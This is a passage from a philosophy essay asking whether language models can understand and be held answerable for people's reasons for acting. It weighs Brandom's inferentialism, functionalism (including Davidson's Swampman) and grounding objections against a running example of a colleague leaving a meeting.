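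The example of the shoppers supports his case. If one of them said her pair was better made, a friend could have asked her to show where, so she was answerable for a reason she had not acted on. Being answerable for your reasons is therefore different from being right about them, and a model could be right about its reasons without being answerable for them.

This can do some harm. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to describe how, when a text states a claim more strongly than the evidence allows, readers take it as settled and build on it, and nobody holds its source to account. If a model writes that Ruth left because she felt humiliated, rather than that she may have left for that reason, the manager might plan his next conversation with her around a feeling she never had.

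But Fenoglio goes too far if he means that behaviour has no bearing on who should have this position. Adults let children into the practice gradually, as they show that they can give reasons, stick to them and accept correction. Adults still have to decide to treat children as answerable, but they base that decision on what the children do. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. If they did, a court or an employer would presumably want to know whether a system kept to its commitments and whether penalties made any difference to it. It is not obvious that they would also need to know whether it had ever engaged bodily with others, for example by exchanging looks.

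The embodied base is very likely part of how people become participants, and it may largely explain why they care what others think of their answers. The argument that every participant must have this base is weak. There is a stronger argument that explaining other people, however well, does not make something a participant.

### Is the right organisation enough?

Functionalists would consider most of this attention to history misplaced. They define a mental state by its role, which includes what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what it leads to. David Lewis reached this view by collecting what everybody supposedly knows about the mind, such as that people tend to avoid what they fear, and taking "fear" to name whatever fits the description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that ordinary people think of mental states this way. But a functionalist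 can give up the claim about ordinary people and keep the definition. If understanding reasons is also a matter of functional organisation, then anything with the right organisation understands them, whether it is a person raised in a family or an AI system trained in a data centre.

Davidson devised the best-known test of this idea in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by accident produces an exact copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson said it could not mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe. If you told the copy about Ruth, it would explain her behaviour exactly as well as Davidson would. Ludwig's remark that we judge people's concepts by what they can do seems to count in the copy's favour.

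Van Dijk and colleagues reach a similar position on more practical grounds. They say that we can't observe understanding in each other, and that we attribute it because doing so helps us predict what people will do without knowing how their brains work. They suggest asking when it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a language model, instead of whether its understanding is real.

On the functionalist reply, a system with the right organisation can suggest reasons that make sense, even if it never had a childhood of bodily engagement with others. It can also work out which reason someone acted on, provided that it has the evidence. If someone acted on a phone message that nobody recorded, the right organisation won't be enough to discover that. The reply also leaves open whether any particular model has the right organisation. The smaller OLMo 2 models, which the word "thinks"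 easily misled, clearly did not quite have it.

The functionalist has more trouble accounting for how people answer for their own reasons. Suppose lightning had produced a copy of Ruth on the morning after the meeting. The copy would seem to remember leaving and could give a perfect explanation, but it did not leave, and the manager would be wrong to blame it. Whether a person must answer for an action therefore depends on history, but the history that matters here is who did what on the day of the meeting, not how they interacted with others in infancy.

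### Is it enough to know what follows from what?

Inferentialists think that the meaning of a word lies mainly in the inferences it allows. If you say that a figure is rectangular, you are committed to its having several sides. Many inferences are less strict. Brandom's example is the sailors' saying that a red sky in the morning is a warning. The red sky gives you some reason to expect a storm, but a rising barometer may cancel that reason. Nearly all inferences about people's reasons for acting can be cancelled in this way. If Ruth has just lost her project, you have some reason to think that she left because she was hurt, until you hear about the message.

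Someone who makes such inferences well, and knows when to take them back, seems to understand a great deal about being hurt. She knows that Ruth would probably have stayed if the project had been safe, that Ruth may be cool towards the manager tomorrow, and that an apology might help. Most of this knowledge can be found in writing. Brandom contrasts a person who understands "red" with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot doesn't understand the word, because it doesn't know that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green. A text-trained model is almost the parrot's opposite, because it can make many inferences about red but has no contact with red things.

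Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations among words can't be enough, because indefinitely many networks of representations are equally coherent, and something outside the network has to explain why ours fits the world we live in. Brandom would agree with part of this. He counts seeing a red thing among the circumstances in which you may call it red, and getting up and leaving among the consequences of saying that you will. A model trained on text has these links to perception and action only through the people who wrote the text.

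How much this matters depends on the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a word like "and" may need nothing beyond its relations to other words. "Red" plainly needs more, and "want" seems to fall in between. Much of its meaning lies in how wanting combines with believing to produce an action, the pattern Hutto finds in stories. But people also see what a child wants when she strains towards a biscuit, and they would probably not have the word without such cases.

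The inferentialist reply is very strong as an account of how we suggest reasons. To suggest a reason for Ruth's leaving, we mostly infer the action from a belief and a desire, then check that inference against whatever else we know about her. The reply helps less with finding the reason she acted on, because the transcript supports more than one. Better reasoning can rank those reasons, but it can't recover details the transcript leaves out, such as the phone under the table.

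It helps least with taking part, because Brandom's own theory requires people to undertake commitments as well as to see what follows from them. On his account, a model that kept a perfect record of what everyone in the meeting had committed themselves to would still not have committed itself to anything.
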